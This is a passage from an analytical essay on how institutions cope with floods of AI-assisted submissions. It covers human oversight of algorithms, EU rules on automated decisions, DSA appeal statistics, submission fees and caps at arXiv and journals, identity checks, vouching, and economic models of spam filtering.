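Governments often allow algorithms as long as a person oversees them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it.

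Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. When American judges override risk scores, they frequently do so to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

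Green adds that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes matters worse, because it gives agencies a reason to adopt algorithms they should have rejected. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing partly because judges kept discretion over how to use them. When a decision turns out badly, the supplier and the agency can blame the judge or caseworker who had the final say.

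The court rulings are good evidence that human discretion can make a flawed tool acceptable. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is less certain. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of the tool's errors. They had the report as well as the score, which presumably helped.

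Green opposes letting the algorithm decide alone, even if the judges' record shows that people override good advice badly, because an algorithm applies fixed rules and can't respond to unusual circumstances. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. An agency in the position of the gatekeeper with 500 flagged items would have to show that reviewers could catch mistakes in 36 seconds. But an agency facing a sudden flood might adopt a filter as an emergency measure long before this process could finish.

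### What happens to expertise

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), law professors at Boston University, argue more broadly in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institutions" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine or education. People pass these on, along with their know-how, by working together. If software takes over part of that work, experienced staff get out of practice and newcomers never learn it, so fewer people can recognise the software's mistakes.

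Hartzog and Silbey also argue that automation hides rules people might otherwise challenge. A patient whose insurer uses a filter to decide which bills to pay may learn only that the cost has gone up. Staff lose chances to object too. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who refused to report an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a false alarm.

If they are right about expertise, delegation could be hard to undo. A court that let software assess routine claims for ten years might have few people left who could assess them unaided, even if the number of claims fell. But the evidence for lasting damage is still thin. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which workers reported putting in less effort, but the survey didn't measure whether they had lost skill. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which AI improved people's immediate performance but left them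 less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, according to the abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* For someone who can't afford a lawyer, imperfect AI help may be better than no help. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both articles for Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, thinks people were losing their commitment to institutions before AI arrived, and that AI speeds this up.

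Perlman's question applies to filters too. Editors and recruiters rejected people without giving reasons long before they had software to help. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants. An opaque filter could therefore treat people better than the official it replaces.

Reviewing a filter's decisions may change the kind of mistakes people make. Beck and colleagues cite research finding that people who correct a machine's labels make more systematic errors, while people who label material on their own make more random ones. Several employers whose reviewers check the same filter's decisions may therefore all reject the same good applicant.

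### What European law requires

The European Union has gone further than most governments in requiring human involvement, but one of its main rules isn't in force yet.

| Rule | Main requirement | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | No solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions | Yes, since 2018 |
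| Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 17 | Platforms must give users reasons for restricting their content or accounts | Yes, for platforms generally since February 2024 |
| DSA, Article 20 | Platforms must not decide complaints solely by automated means | Yes, for platforms generally since February 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems | No, the first deadline is 2 December 2027 |

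Article 22 of the GDPR could cover a refused loan or benefit claim, but probably not a rejected short story. A gatekeeper can't avoid the article by having someone approve every output without reading it, because official guidance quoted by Green requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture".

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored a person whom a lender then refused a loan, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The ruling concerned credit, but the same reasoning might apply to software that ranks job applicants if recruiters rely heavily enough on the ranking.

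Under the DSA, platforms must tell users what facts a moderation decision relied on, whether automation was used and how to challenge the decision. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that the DSA's public database of these decisions leaves out how to challenge them. Its entries should still show automation, but *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that Facebook and Instagram recorded no fully automated moderation in the database, although they described extensive use of it in their own reports. Outsiders therefore can't rely on the database to learn when a person was involved.

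Enforcement of the rule on complaints is also unclear. A question in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) asked the Commission how it checks that platforms don't decide complaints by automated means alone.

The AI Act's high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, public benefits and courts. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing these systems must be able to understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and decide not to use their output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August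 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

Even then, the law may miss the main cause of nominal review. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on companies that provide AI doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A supplier can warn a benefits office about automation bias, but the office decides how many cases each reviewer handles in a day.

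### What appeals can and can't show

Appeals give some idea of what happens when a person reviews a moderation decision. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the decisions that users appealed internally. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculated a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025 from the largest platforms' own reports. Automattic published separate figures for Tumblr, which it owns.

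Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, whose decisions don't bind the platforms. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, decided about 10,300 cases between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Who reviewed the decision | Cases | Went against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms themselves, first two years | 165 million | 30% |
| Largest platforms themselves, second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
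| Tumblr itself, second half of 2025, without duplicates | 7,423 | 47% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| All dispute bodies, second half of 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |

The last figure makes the platforms look worse than they probably are. Appeals Centre Europe decided 72% of its cases for the user by default, because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Counting those cases would raise the share it decided for the user from 59% to 88%. User Rights, a German dispute body, found 84.4% of platform decisions unjustified, but *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, explains that User Rights also decided many cases on the basis of missing information.

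The 59% also combines opposite mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 52% of the removals it reviewed and with 63% of the decisions to leave reported content up. Stricter filters might lower the second rate and raise the first.

Maynard treats the reversal rate as the closest measure of a platform's error rate, but people choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 8,000 of them (40%). Its error rate is 0.8% if the other 980,000 removals were all correct, but 5.7% if 5% of them were wrong. The appeals data would be the same in both cases, so the platform would need to check a random sample of all removals to distinguish them.

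People who know they broke a rule have little reason to appeal, which pushes the reversal rate above the true error rate. Others never notice the restriction or don't think an appeal is worth the trouble, so their cases aren't counted. Reversal rates also vary by service, from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Some sellers may win by supplying a missing document, which doesn't necessarily mean the original decision was wrong. YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints in the same half-year, which suggests that it receives many hopeless ones.

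A low reversal rate doesn't prove that a filter is good. If reviewers spent a few seconds on each appeal and always backed the original decision, the rate would be zero.

### Telling real oversight from nominal

Time per case, which is the reviewers' working hours divided by the number of cases, is the easiest thing to check. The largest platforms' 45.3 million complaints would take about 4,400 full-time staff at six minutes per complaint, or 440 at 36 seconds. Together, companies of that size could afford 4,400 staff, so volume alone doesn't force them into nominal review. The DSA doesn't set a minimum time, and a decision is no longer solely automated if a person spends 36 seconds on the complaint.

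Having time to review a case helps little if the reviewer can't reverse the decision. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights, report that TikTok ended up handling content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Even an employee with formal power to reverse a filter may be reluctant to use it if every reversal needs a manager's approval and agreeing with the filter doesn't.

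Reviewers also need to see the material and the reasons for the decision. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to decide a case, so its staff are not rushed. But it had received the relevant content and ruled in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts. A caseworker who sees a risk score without the facts behind it similarly lacks the information needed to review the decision.

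Finally, someone has to be able to change the rule. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 65 of the 100 removals it reviewed under platforms' policies on restricted goods and services. The disputes that reach it may be unusual, but this result is still a good reason to re-examine how platforms apply those policies. Correcting a faulty rule helps more people than reversing the 65 decisions, because it also helps those who never appealed. Changing a threshold takes no more staff when a filter handles 5,000 items a day than when it handles 500, so a gatekeeper can still change the rule when it can no longer read every case.

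## Can quotas, fees or identity checks replace content filters?

An institution that receives too much to read can limit what comes in by charging senders, capping how much each one sends, admitting only people it can identify, or no longer accepting material at all. None of these measures requires a program that evaluates text. If they keep the volume within what staff can read, the institution isn't forced to let AI filters decide. But they also turn away some honest senders without looking at what they sent.

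### Why email never got postage

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle specific to each email and attach the answer. In a later version, the sender's computer searches for a number that, when scrambled together with the recipient's address and the date, gives a binary result starting with 20 zeros. That takes about a million attempts, but the recipient's computer can check the answer in one. Someone who writes ten emails a day would hardly notice the delay, while a spammer who sends ten million would need a lot of computers.

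Spammers had many computers to solve the puzzles with. Heckerman, who helped build Microsoft's first learning filters, reports that one botnet operator rented out infected machines for $3 a month each. If each message requires a ten-second puzzle, one machine can send about 259,000 messages a month, so the puzzles would add only $12 to the cost of a million messages. A spammer who makes $50 from one message in 100,000 earns $500 per million. Each puzzle would have to take about seven minutes to wipe out those earnings. A club would then need to run one computer for 25 days to email a newsletter to its 5,000 members.

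In 2004, Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated more carefully how hard a puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be to restrain spammers who used stolen computers. The two answers were similar. Records from a large internet provider showed that puzzles that hard would stop a significant number of legitimate senders from sending their usual amount of mail. Recipients could exempt newsletters they had signed up for, but that wouldn't help a business that answers enquiries from strangers.

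Money has an advantage over computing time, because the recipient can keep it. *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2004) proposed a refundable bond. A stranger who wants to write to someone leaves a small deposit with a third party, and the recipient sets the amount. After opening the message, the recipient can keep the deposit for any reason. If the recipient does nothing, the sender gets it back. People the recipient already knows pay nothing.

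Suppose each message requires a 20-cent deposit, which recipients keep from 2% of honest strangers and 90% of spammers (invented rates). An honest message then costs 0.4 cents on average and a spam message 18 cents, or $180,000 per million spam messages. No program has to guess what a message is about, and a misleading subject line doesn't help the spammer.

Loder and colleagues show that a bond can leave recipients better off than a free filter that never makes a mistake. For example, a message might take 10 cents' worth of the recipient's time, give the recipient 4 cents of benefit and be worth 50 cents to the sender. A perfect filter blocks it because the recipient's time is worth more than the benefit. With a 20-cent bond, the recipient can read the message and keep the deposit, and both come out ahead. Loder and colleagues think charities, political campaigns and people seeking interviews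 might send messages like this. The scheme depends on recipients' honesty, since nothing stops them from keeping the deposit on a message they were glad to get.

Challenge-response systems required a little human effort from senders instead. They held mail from unknown senders and replied with a test that only a person was supposed to pass. This blocked useful automatic mail, such as account updates from banks and shops. Spammers also forged return addresses, so many of the tests went to people who had not sent the original mail.

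All these schemes were hard to start for the same reason. Puzzles and small payments work only if most people use them, and most people won't use them until they expect them to work, which Heckerman calls a catch-22. Someone who demanded a deposit in 2004 would have lost nearly all mail from strangers, who had no way to pay it. A filter, by contrast, helped its first user immediately and required nothing from senders. Microsoft put puzzles into Outlook 2007, the first large-scale use of the idea, and later dropped them.

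But Heckerman reports that economic methods were surprisingly successful at stopping people from sending spam *out* of services such as Hotmail. Hotmail could set conditions for its own accounts without anyone else's agreement. A journal or magazine that controls its submission form can do the same, so email's failure to adopt postage is a poor guide to whether submission fees would work.

### Paying to submit

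The journal California Management Review started charging for submissions on 1 September 2026. According to Lawford, it cited a sharp increase in manuscripts as a reason and said that its existing caps had not been enough. IJCAI-ECAI, an AI conference, charged $100 per paper in 2026 but waived the fee if none of the authors had another paper under submission. The fee therefore falls on the people who cause most of the work rather than on a newcomer with a single paper.

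A fee is simple to explain and doesn't require anyone to know how a program scored the text. But it selects for willingness to pay, which may have little to do with quality. A researcher whose university covers the fee will submit a weak paper that a better researcher without a grant would not submit. Scammers may also pay with stolen cards, as Clarke feared at Clarkesworld.

A small fee is also weak protection against fraud. Under the assumptions of Heiding and colleagues' phishing experiment, a tailored email earned $1.73 on average, so a fraudster could pay $1 to send each one and still make money. A $2 fee would make those emails unprofitable, but it would also deter most people who want to ask a stranger a question.

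Some conferences require authors to help with reviewing if they submit papers. For 2026, ICLR required each paper to have at least one author who had registered to review three or more papers, and would otherwise reject the paper unread. This rule brings in reviewers along with papers, which a fee alone doesn't do. ICLR exempted papers with no author qualified to review, because it wanted to encourage newcomers. These papers, about a fifth of the total, added to the reviewing load without bringing in reviewers.

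### Capping each sender

The best-known cap is arXiv's. Since 1 October 2026, each person can submit at most two papers per calendar month, in any field. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast people could produce papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few who went far beyond it. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The papers submitted that month also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

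闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years, while other categories roughly doubled. The cap applies equally to all categories. It also counts papers that arXiv rejects, because moderators have already spent time on them.

Several journals have gone further and capped submissions. The Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory, or JPART (2026), received 45 to 50 papers a month in autumn 2023 and 119 in April 2026. In July it began a one-year trial of a cap. Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) introduced an annual quota the same month, after its submissions had tripled in a year. Lawford quotes its editors as saying many people had sent "four to six papers within one or two weeks". The Accounting Review has a cap too. The US National Institutes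 of Health limits how many grant applications each lead researcher can submit (Texas A&M, *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review*, 2026).

| Gatekeeper | Limit | Whose allowance each item uses |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 a month | The submitter's only |
| JPART, from 2027 | 3 a year, or 2 if editors reject both without review | Every author's |
| The Accounting Review | 8 new papers in any 24 months | Each author's |
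| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers, only one of which can lack a qualified reviewer among its authors | Every author's |
| National Institutes of Health | 6 applications a year | The lead researcher's |

How a quota counts co-authors (last column) matters a great deal. arXiv counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so five colleagues who take turns can post ten joint papers a month. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this. JPART counts a paper against every author, so the same five people could submit 15 papers a year if each wrote alone, but only three if they wrote every paper together. This closes the loophole but also penalises genuine teamwork. In *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, Shah objects to counting a paper in full against every co-author, because that treats a solo paper and a large collaboration alike. He proposes a "harmonic"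 quota that takes co-authorship into account, and TMLR has adopted a version of it.

ICLR's caps are less restrictive than they look. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than 20 papers the year before, and none of them had more than 20 accepted. The organisers doubt that anyone can contribute meaningfully to 20 papers, but they set the cap that high to protect junior researchers whose supervisors put their names on everything. The one-paper limit on papers without a qualified reviewer affects more people. About 40% of such papers, or roughly 8% of all submissions, had authors who had submitted several of them. Since each author can keep one, the limit would have removed only some of these papers.

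The limit turns away some people who aren't spammers. ICLR rejected a quarter of these papers without review in 2026 and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate, but it called many of them excellent. It says experienced researchers from other fields may lose out if they haven't published at the listed conferences, as may junior researchers with several good papers waiting. It also worries that qualified reviewers will offer to put their names on papers they didn't work on, which would get a newcomer past the limit.

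### What the caps have done so far

arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, the first month of its cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was a record, and 4% more than in September. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by an average of just under 3% a month. One month can't show what would have happened without the cap, or whether the papers got better, but the cap clearly didn't bring the total down.

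A per-person cap restrains only the most prolific senders. If 20,000 people submit two papers each, they can all stay within the cap while arXiv still gets 40,000. Lawford points out that neither quotas nor fees directly control how many people take part, and that authors can send their surplus papers to platforms without a cap.

The most prominent quota, arXiv's cap, works alongside a content filter. CERN Courier reports that a quality-assurance tool and human moderators flag papers for closer review, and that the number held back this way has risen even faster than the rejection rate. The Decoder reports that in computer science, arXiv now takes review articles and position papers only after peer review elsewhere. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation tools.

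The journals' caps are stricter and might do more. JPART will reassess its cap in June 2027. That cap also depends on human judgment, because it bars an author from a third submission only if editors have looked at the first two and thought neither worth reviewing.

### When a cap beats a fee

A cap could improve what people send even if it doesn't reduce the total. In Lawford's model, an author has *M* papers ready and may submit *K* of them. Each paper's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the author submits the best *K*, their average value is

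1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1))

Suppose an author has ten papers whose values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best has an expected value of 10/11 and the next best 9/11, so if the author can submit only two and picks those, their expected average is 19/22, or about 0.86. Without a cap, the author might submit all ten, with an expected average of 0.5.

Now suppose AI helps the same author produce 20 papers. The best two average 0.93. Most of the extra papers may be weak, but the author doesn't submit those, so under a cap, easier writing means the gatekeeper gets better papers without having more to read.

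A fee can cut the number of papers by the same amount as the cap, and the papers submitted will be slightly better on average if every author reacts to the fee in the same way. Authors with ten papers each would submit only those worth more than 0.8, which is two per author on average, and the average value would be 0.90. An author with four papers above 0.8 could send all four and an author with none would send nothing, whereas under the cap each would send two.

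But authors don't all react to the fee in the same way. In a simple version of the model with these numbers, the cap does better than the fee once the standard deviation of authors' sensitivity to the fee exceeds about 15% of the average. The difference in sensitivity between a well-funded laboratory and a student paying personally is surely far larger. The fee also does worse if it mainly deters authors with the best work, and better if it mainly deters those with the weakest.

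When papers are plentiful, a fee can shut some people out completely. In Lawford's example, every author has 12 papers, and half the authors are 1.5 times as sensitive to the fee as the rest. If the fee is high enough to hold submissions to an average of two per author, the more sensitive half submit nothing and the others submit four each. The average value is 0.83, compared with 0.88 under a cap of two per author. As AI makes papers more abundant, the gatekeeper must keep raising the fee to hold the total steady, which makes this exclusion more likely.

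All of this assumes that authors can tell their better papers from their worse ones. If they can, a cap works even if everyone is overconfident. In a survey that Lawford cites, authors at a computer science conference typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance when the real rate was about 25%. If authors choose which papers to submit at random, a cap still limits the volume, but the average quality stays at 0.5.

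There is some evidence that researchers can pick out their own best papers. Authors' rankings of their own papers at ICML predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. ICML now uses these rankings to flag papers whose review scores differ greatly from what the author's ranking would suggest. The people who worry gatekeepers most seem least able to choose well. ICLR describes authors who use AI to generate papers whose main claims they can't understand or verify, which leaves them little basis for picking the best one. A cap limits how much both a busy laboratory and a paper mill can send, but I expect it to get better papers out of the laboratory.

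Lawford compares only the average value of what reviewers read. A full accounting would also include good papers that never appear, the fee income, and the work authors create by resubmitting rejected papers elsewhere.

### Counting people

A cap per person works only if whoever enforces it can tell people apart. Otherwise, anyone who uses up one allowance can open another account. Loder and colleagues wrote that if an email recipient accepts one message from each stranger, a spammer will invent a new identity for every message. Sender authentication has the same weakness, since spammers can register new domains.

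Existing checks differ in how much they prove about who someone is. SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, requires submitters to have an ORCID, a free identifying number for researchers. An ORCID makes it easier to connect someone's papers, but anyone can sign up for one. Paid verification can be worse than none. In November 2022, Twitter began selling verification ticks for $8 a month, which proved only that someone had paid. Somebody bought one for an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Gmail's scheme for political senders has stricter requirements, including registration with an election authority.

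A gatekeeper can enforce a cap without knowing anyone's name, as long as it knows that each account belongs to a different person. In 2024 researchers from universities, OpenAI, Microsoft and other organisations proposed "personhood credentials" for this purpose. An issuer such as a government would check that an applicant was a real person who didn't already have a credential from it. The holder's phone could then prove to a website that it had a valid credential without revealing whose it was. Each site would see a different pseudonym for the holder, which would stay the same on every visit. A journal could therefore count a person's submissions, but two journals couldn't compare their records to work out who the person was.

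World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offers something similar to people who let a device scan their irises. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data in the country. An iris can identify someone reliably because it is distinctive and hardly changes, but this also means nobody can replace theirs after a leak. People can replace identity documents, but hundreds of millions have no official proof of identity. A dissident or whistleblower might also reasonably doubt a government's promise that it can't trace a credential.

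Even a perfect identity credential proves very little about a message, because the holder can rent the credential to a spammer or paste in text from a chatbot. Credentials let institutions enforce quotas and make bans last, but someone still has to decide which submissions deserve attention.

### Vouching

Open-source software projects have tried relying on personal trust. Anyone can propose a change to the code, and maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to review it. In early 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, the developer of the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch. A project keeps a public list of people its maintainers vouch for and can automatically close proposals from anyone else. Projects can also use each other's lists. Maintainers decide whom to trust, and the software enforces their decisions.

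arXiv has required new authors to obtain an endorsement since 2004. For years a university email address was generally enough, but in January 2026 arXiv tightened the rule, so most first-time authors without an earlier paper there need an established author to endorse them. It also uses a track record to restore trust. According to CERN Courier, authors returning from a suspension may have to submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three times, before arXiv lifts the restriction.

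Vouching is hardest on people who don't know anyone. A student at a small university may write a good paper and have no one to vouch for them. The older signals, which took effort to produce, at least let a stranger earn attention. Loder and colleagues cite research showing that where new identities are easy to create, newcomers inevitably have to "pay their dues" before others trust them. A project can make this easier by letting strangers introduce themselves in a short message before they send any code, though those messages are easy to generate too.

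Trust can also go to the wrong person. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful work for more than two years and become a maintainer before adding the backdoor. Few spammers would go to that much trouble, but an attacker who did would benefit from a vouching system that led maintainers to stop reading trusted people's code.

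### Closing the channel

For about three months from November 2025, SocArXiv turned away most new papers about AI, though it accepted some empirical social science case by case. Cohen (2026), its director, says the pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators, push authors towards other outlets and allow time to write a policy. Moderators can usually recognise a paper's subject in seconds, much faster than they can judge its quality. But the rule excluded careful papers about AI models along with careless ones.

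Some rejections don't depend on the paper. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, Turner (2026) describes a journal that rejected his team's work unreviewed because it couldn't keep up with a dramatic increase in submissions. Turner had done his share of reviewing, with 13 manuscripts for another journal in six months. The journal was honest about its reason and didn't let a machine decide, but a mediocre AI judge might have served authors better because it would have given good papers a somewhat higher chance of review.

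Jay Maddock and Meg Patterson, the public health researchers behind the Texas A&M proposal, think limits suit funders better than journals. There are thousands of journals, and publishers can't track what an author submits elsewhere. An author limited to three papers a year at each of ten journals can still submit 30. Maddock and Patterson would instead let AI review simpler studies, such as one-off surveys, and publish them with a label saying so. People would review the more complex studies and a random sample of the simple ones. Their argument is the best case for delegation here, because each journal can protect itself with a cap while the total load on reviewers keeps growing. Journals could share a count of each author's submissions, but they would first have to agree on how to identify authors and whose papers to count.

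A gatekeeper can instead remove the reward for submitting, as the software project curl did. The project makes a free tool for transferring data, and from 2019 it paid people who found security flaws in the tool, spending more than $100,000 on 87 confirmed flaws. The share of reports that turned out to be real fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, blamed much of the decline on people submitting AI output they hadn't checked. He stopped the payments at the end of January 2026, though the project went on accepting reports.

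By April, Stenberg was seeing much less junk, but he was getting more reports than before. Many were very good and found with AI's help, and the reports were taking up hours of his day. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who only wanted the money, but better AI tools probably improved the reports as well. Neither change reduced his workload, and a cap on reports strict enough to reduce it would have left real security flaws unreported.

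## Where could the contest between senders and filters settle?

arXiv capped submissions and curl stopped paying for reports, but neither ended up with less to read. Either may have to change its rules again. A contest like this settles only at an equilibrium, a state in which neither senders nor gatekeepers gain by changing what they do. There can still be plenty of spam at an equilibrium. A mail provider may put up with some because a stricter filter would block too much legitimate mail, while spammers earn just enough to carry on.

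### Why better filters can mean more spam

*The Effect of Filters on Spam Mail* (Reshef and Solan, 2005) divides email users into those with good filters and those with poor ones. Spammers can't tell the groups apart, so they send everyone the same number of messages. A few users are willing to buy, but each buys at most once a year, so all the messages compete for the same sales. Each spammer adds messages until one more would cost more than it brings in.

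In this model, making messages more expensive to send always reduces the total sent. A group that gets a better filter receives less spam, but the effect on other groups depends on the cost of sending. Spammers give up if sending is expensive, but if it is cheap, they may send more in total to make up for the blocked messages, and the group with poor filters then receives more.

In *Analysis of Do-Not-Spam Registry* (2005), Reshef and Solan suggested realistic values for the model, including 200 spammers, a cost of $2 per million messages and a profit of $100 per sale. With those values, improving the best filters, which at the time let through about 4% of spam, increases the total until they let through only about 0.8%. The result depends heavily on the cost of sending. At $30 per million, the bulk rate in Rao and Reiley's later article, the turning point would be about 12%, so improving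 a filter that lets through 4% would already reduce the total. Reshef and Solan also acknowledge that they leave out how filters learn. A spammer who sends more is easier to detect, which should limit any increase.

Plice, Pavlov and Melville reach a similar conclusion in *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* by treating recipients' attention as a shared resource, like a fishery. A spammer keeps the profit from an extra message, but that message makes every other spammer's mail slightly less likely to be read. New spammers join until the average spammer makes no profit. A filter that removes most of everyone's spam leaves inboxes less crowded, so each message that gets through is worth more to the spammer.

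Pavlov, Melville and Plice (2005), in *Mitigating the Tragedy of the Digital Commons*, simulated this contest for an organisation with 10,000 inboxes. After the organisation began filtering in the third year, each inbox received less spam, but spammers sent more in total. The simulation assumes that people respond to a smaller share of messages as volume grows, which research on advertising supports. It also assumes that sending a million messages costs $5,000, which is what legitimate marketers paid and far more than sending them through a botnet cost.

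### A worked example

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this works. Each message costs *c* to send. Senders send a volume *V*, and the filter passes a share *p* of it, so the volume delivered is *pV*. The first delivered message earns *R*. Earnings per message then fall in a straight line as more messages arrive, and reach zero when the delivered volume is 1. (All volumes are in units of that amount.)

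A delivered message therefore earns *R*(1 − *pV*), and a message sent earns *p* times as much on average. New senders enter until these earnings only just cover the cost, so that

*pR*(1 − *pV*) = *c*

Rearranging gives

volume delivered = *pV* = 1 − *c*/(*pR*)

volume sent = *V* = (1 − *c*/(*pR*)) / *p*

Suppose the first delivered message earns 100 times what it cost to send. With a pass rate of 10%, *c*/(*pR*) is 1/(0.1 × 100), or 0.1. The volume delivered is then 0.9, and the volume sent is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The last two columns of the table show the results if the cost of sending falls by 90%.

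| Pass rate | Sent | Delivered | Sent at a tenth of the cost | Delivered at a tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 25 | 0.5 | 47.5 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0.9 |

At the original cost, a filter that blocks 90% of spam reduces the spam recipients get by only about 9%, because senders send nine times as much. The volume sent peaks when the filter lets through 2% of spam, but a filter that lets through half as much stops spam altogether. A mail provider that judged its filters by how much spam arrives at its servers would therefore see the worst figures shortly before the filters succeeded.

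When sending becomes ten times cheaper, the filter that had ended spam lets 0.9 through, almost as much as with no filter. The provider would have to cut the pass rate to 0.1% to end spam again. Generative AI has similarly cut the cost of tailored fraud, but it has cut the cost of bulk spam much less.

Raising the cost works in the opposite direction. With a 2% pass rate, doubling the cost of sending would end spam, whereas with no filter the cost would have to rise a hundredfold. A fee too small to stop spam by itself can therefore be enough alongside a good filter.

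Real senders vary more than those in the example. Some earn far more per message than others, and the most profitable would keep sending after the rest had quit. The example also leaves out legitimate mail, which a filter strict enough to pass only 1% of spam might block too often.

### Sending several versions

In *Spam*, Eaton, MacDonald and Meriluoto (2008) consider a spammer who sends each person several versions of the same advertisement, hoping that at least one gets through. If the filter blocks each version independently with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* versions arrives is 1 − *q*ⁿ.

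Suppose the filter blocks half of all messages, and sending one costs 10% of what the spammer expects to earn from reaching an inbox. Sending a second version of the same message raises the chance that at least one gets through from 50% to 75%, and a third raises it to 87.5%. A fourth would add only about 6 percentage points, which is worth less than the cost of sending it, so the spammer sends three. On average, 1.5 of them arrive. Without a filter, the spammer would have sent only one, so this filter makes the recipient worse off.

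As filters improve, senders at first try more versions of a message, then fewer. If a message costs 4% of what reaching an inbox is worth, the number of versions peaks at about nine per person, when the filter blocks 90%, and falls below one when the filter blocks 96%. If a message costs 0.1%, the same formula puts the peak at about 370 versions per person, when the filter blocks 99.7%.

Eaton and colleagues assume that the filter judges each version independently. A mail provider that recognises the sending server can block all 370 versions at once. The assumption is more realistic for a journal or an employer that judges only the text.

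The evidence on actual spam volumes is mixed. Melville, Stevens and colleagues (2006), in *Unsolicited Commercial E-Mail*, found no growth trend in spam among 47 million messages received over a year, although press reports at the time described rapid growth. Over a longer period, spam's share of email seems to have risen and then fallen, as volume does in the worked example when filters improve. But companies were also shutting down botnets, so filters may not have caused the fall.

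### What stricter rules cost honest senders

Job applicants and students, like spammers, change what they submit to get past a rule. Computer scientists study how to design rules with this in mind, and call the field strategic classification.

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that would get a message past the filter, and makes them unless they cost more than the message would earn. The filter's designer then builds a new filter that accounts for those changes. Dalvi and colleagues proved that a simplified version of the game always has an equilibrium, but left the general case open. They assumed that each side knows the other's costs, which they admitted was unlikely in practice.

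*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the gatekeeper publishes its rule and plans for how people will respond. In its example, a school learns that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school uses this to choose pupils, parents can fill the attic with books nobody reads. The school would do better to rely on things that are hard to fake.

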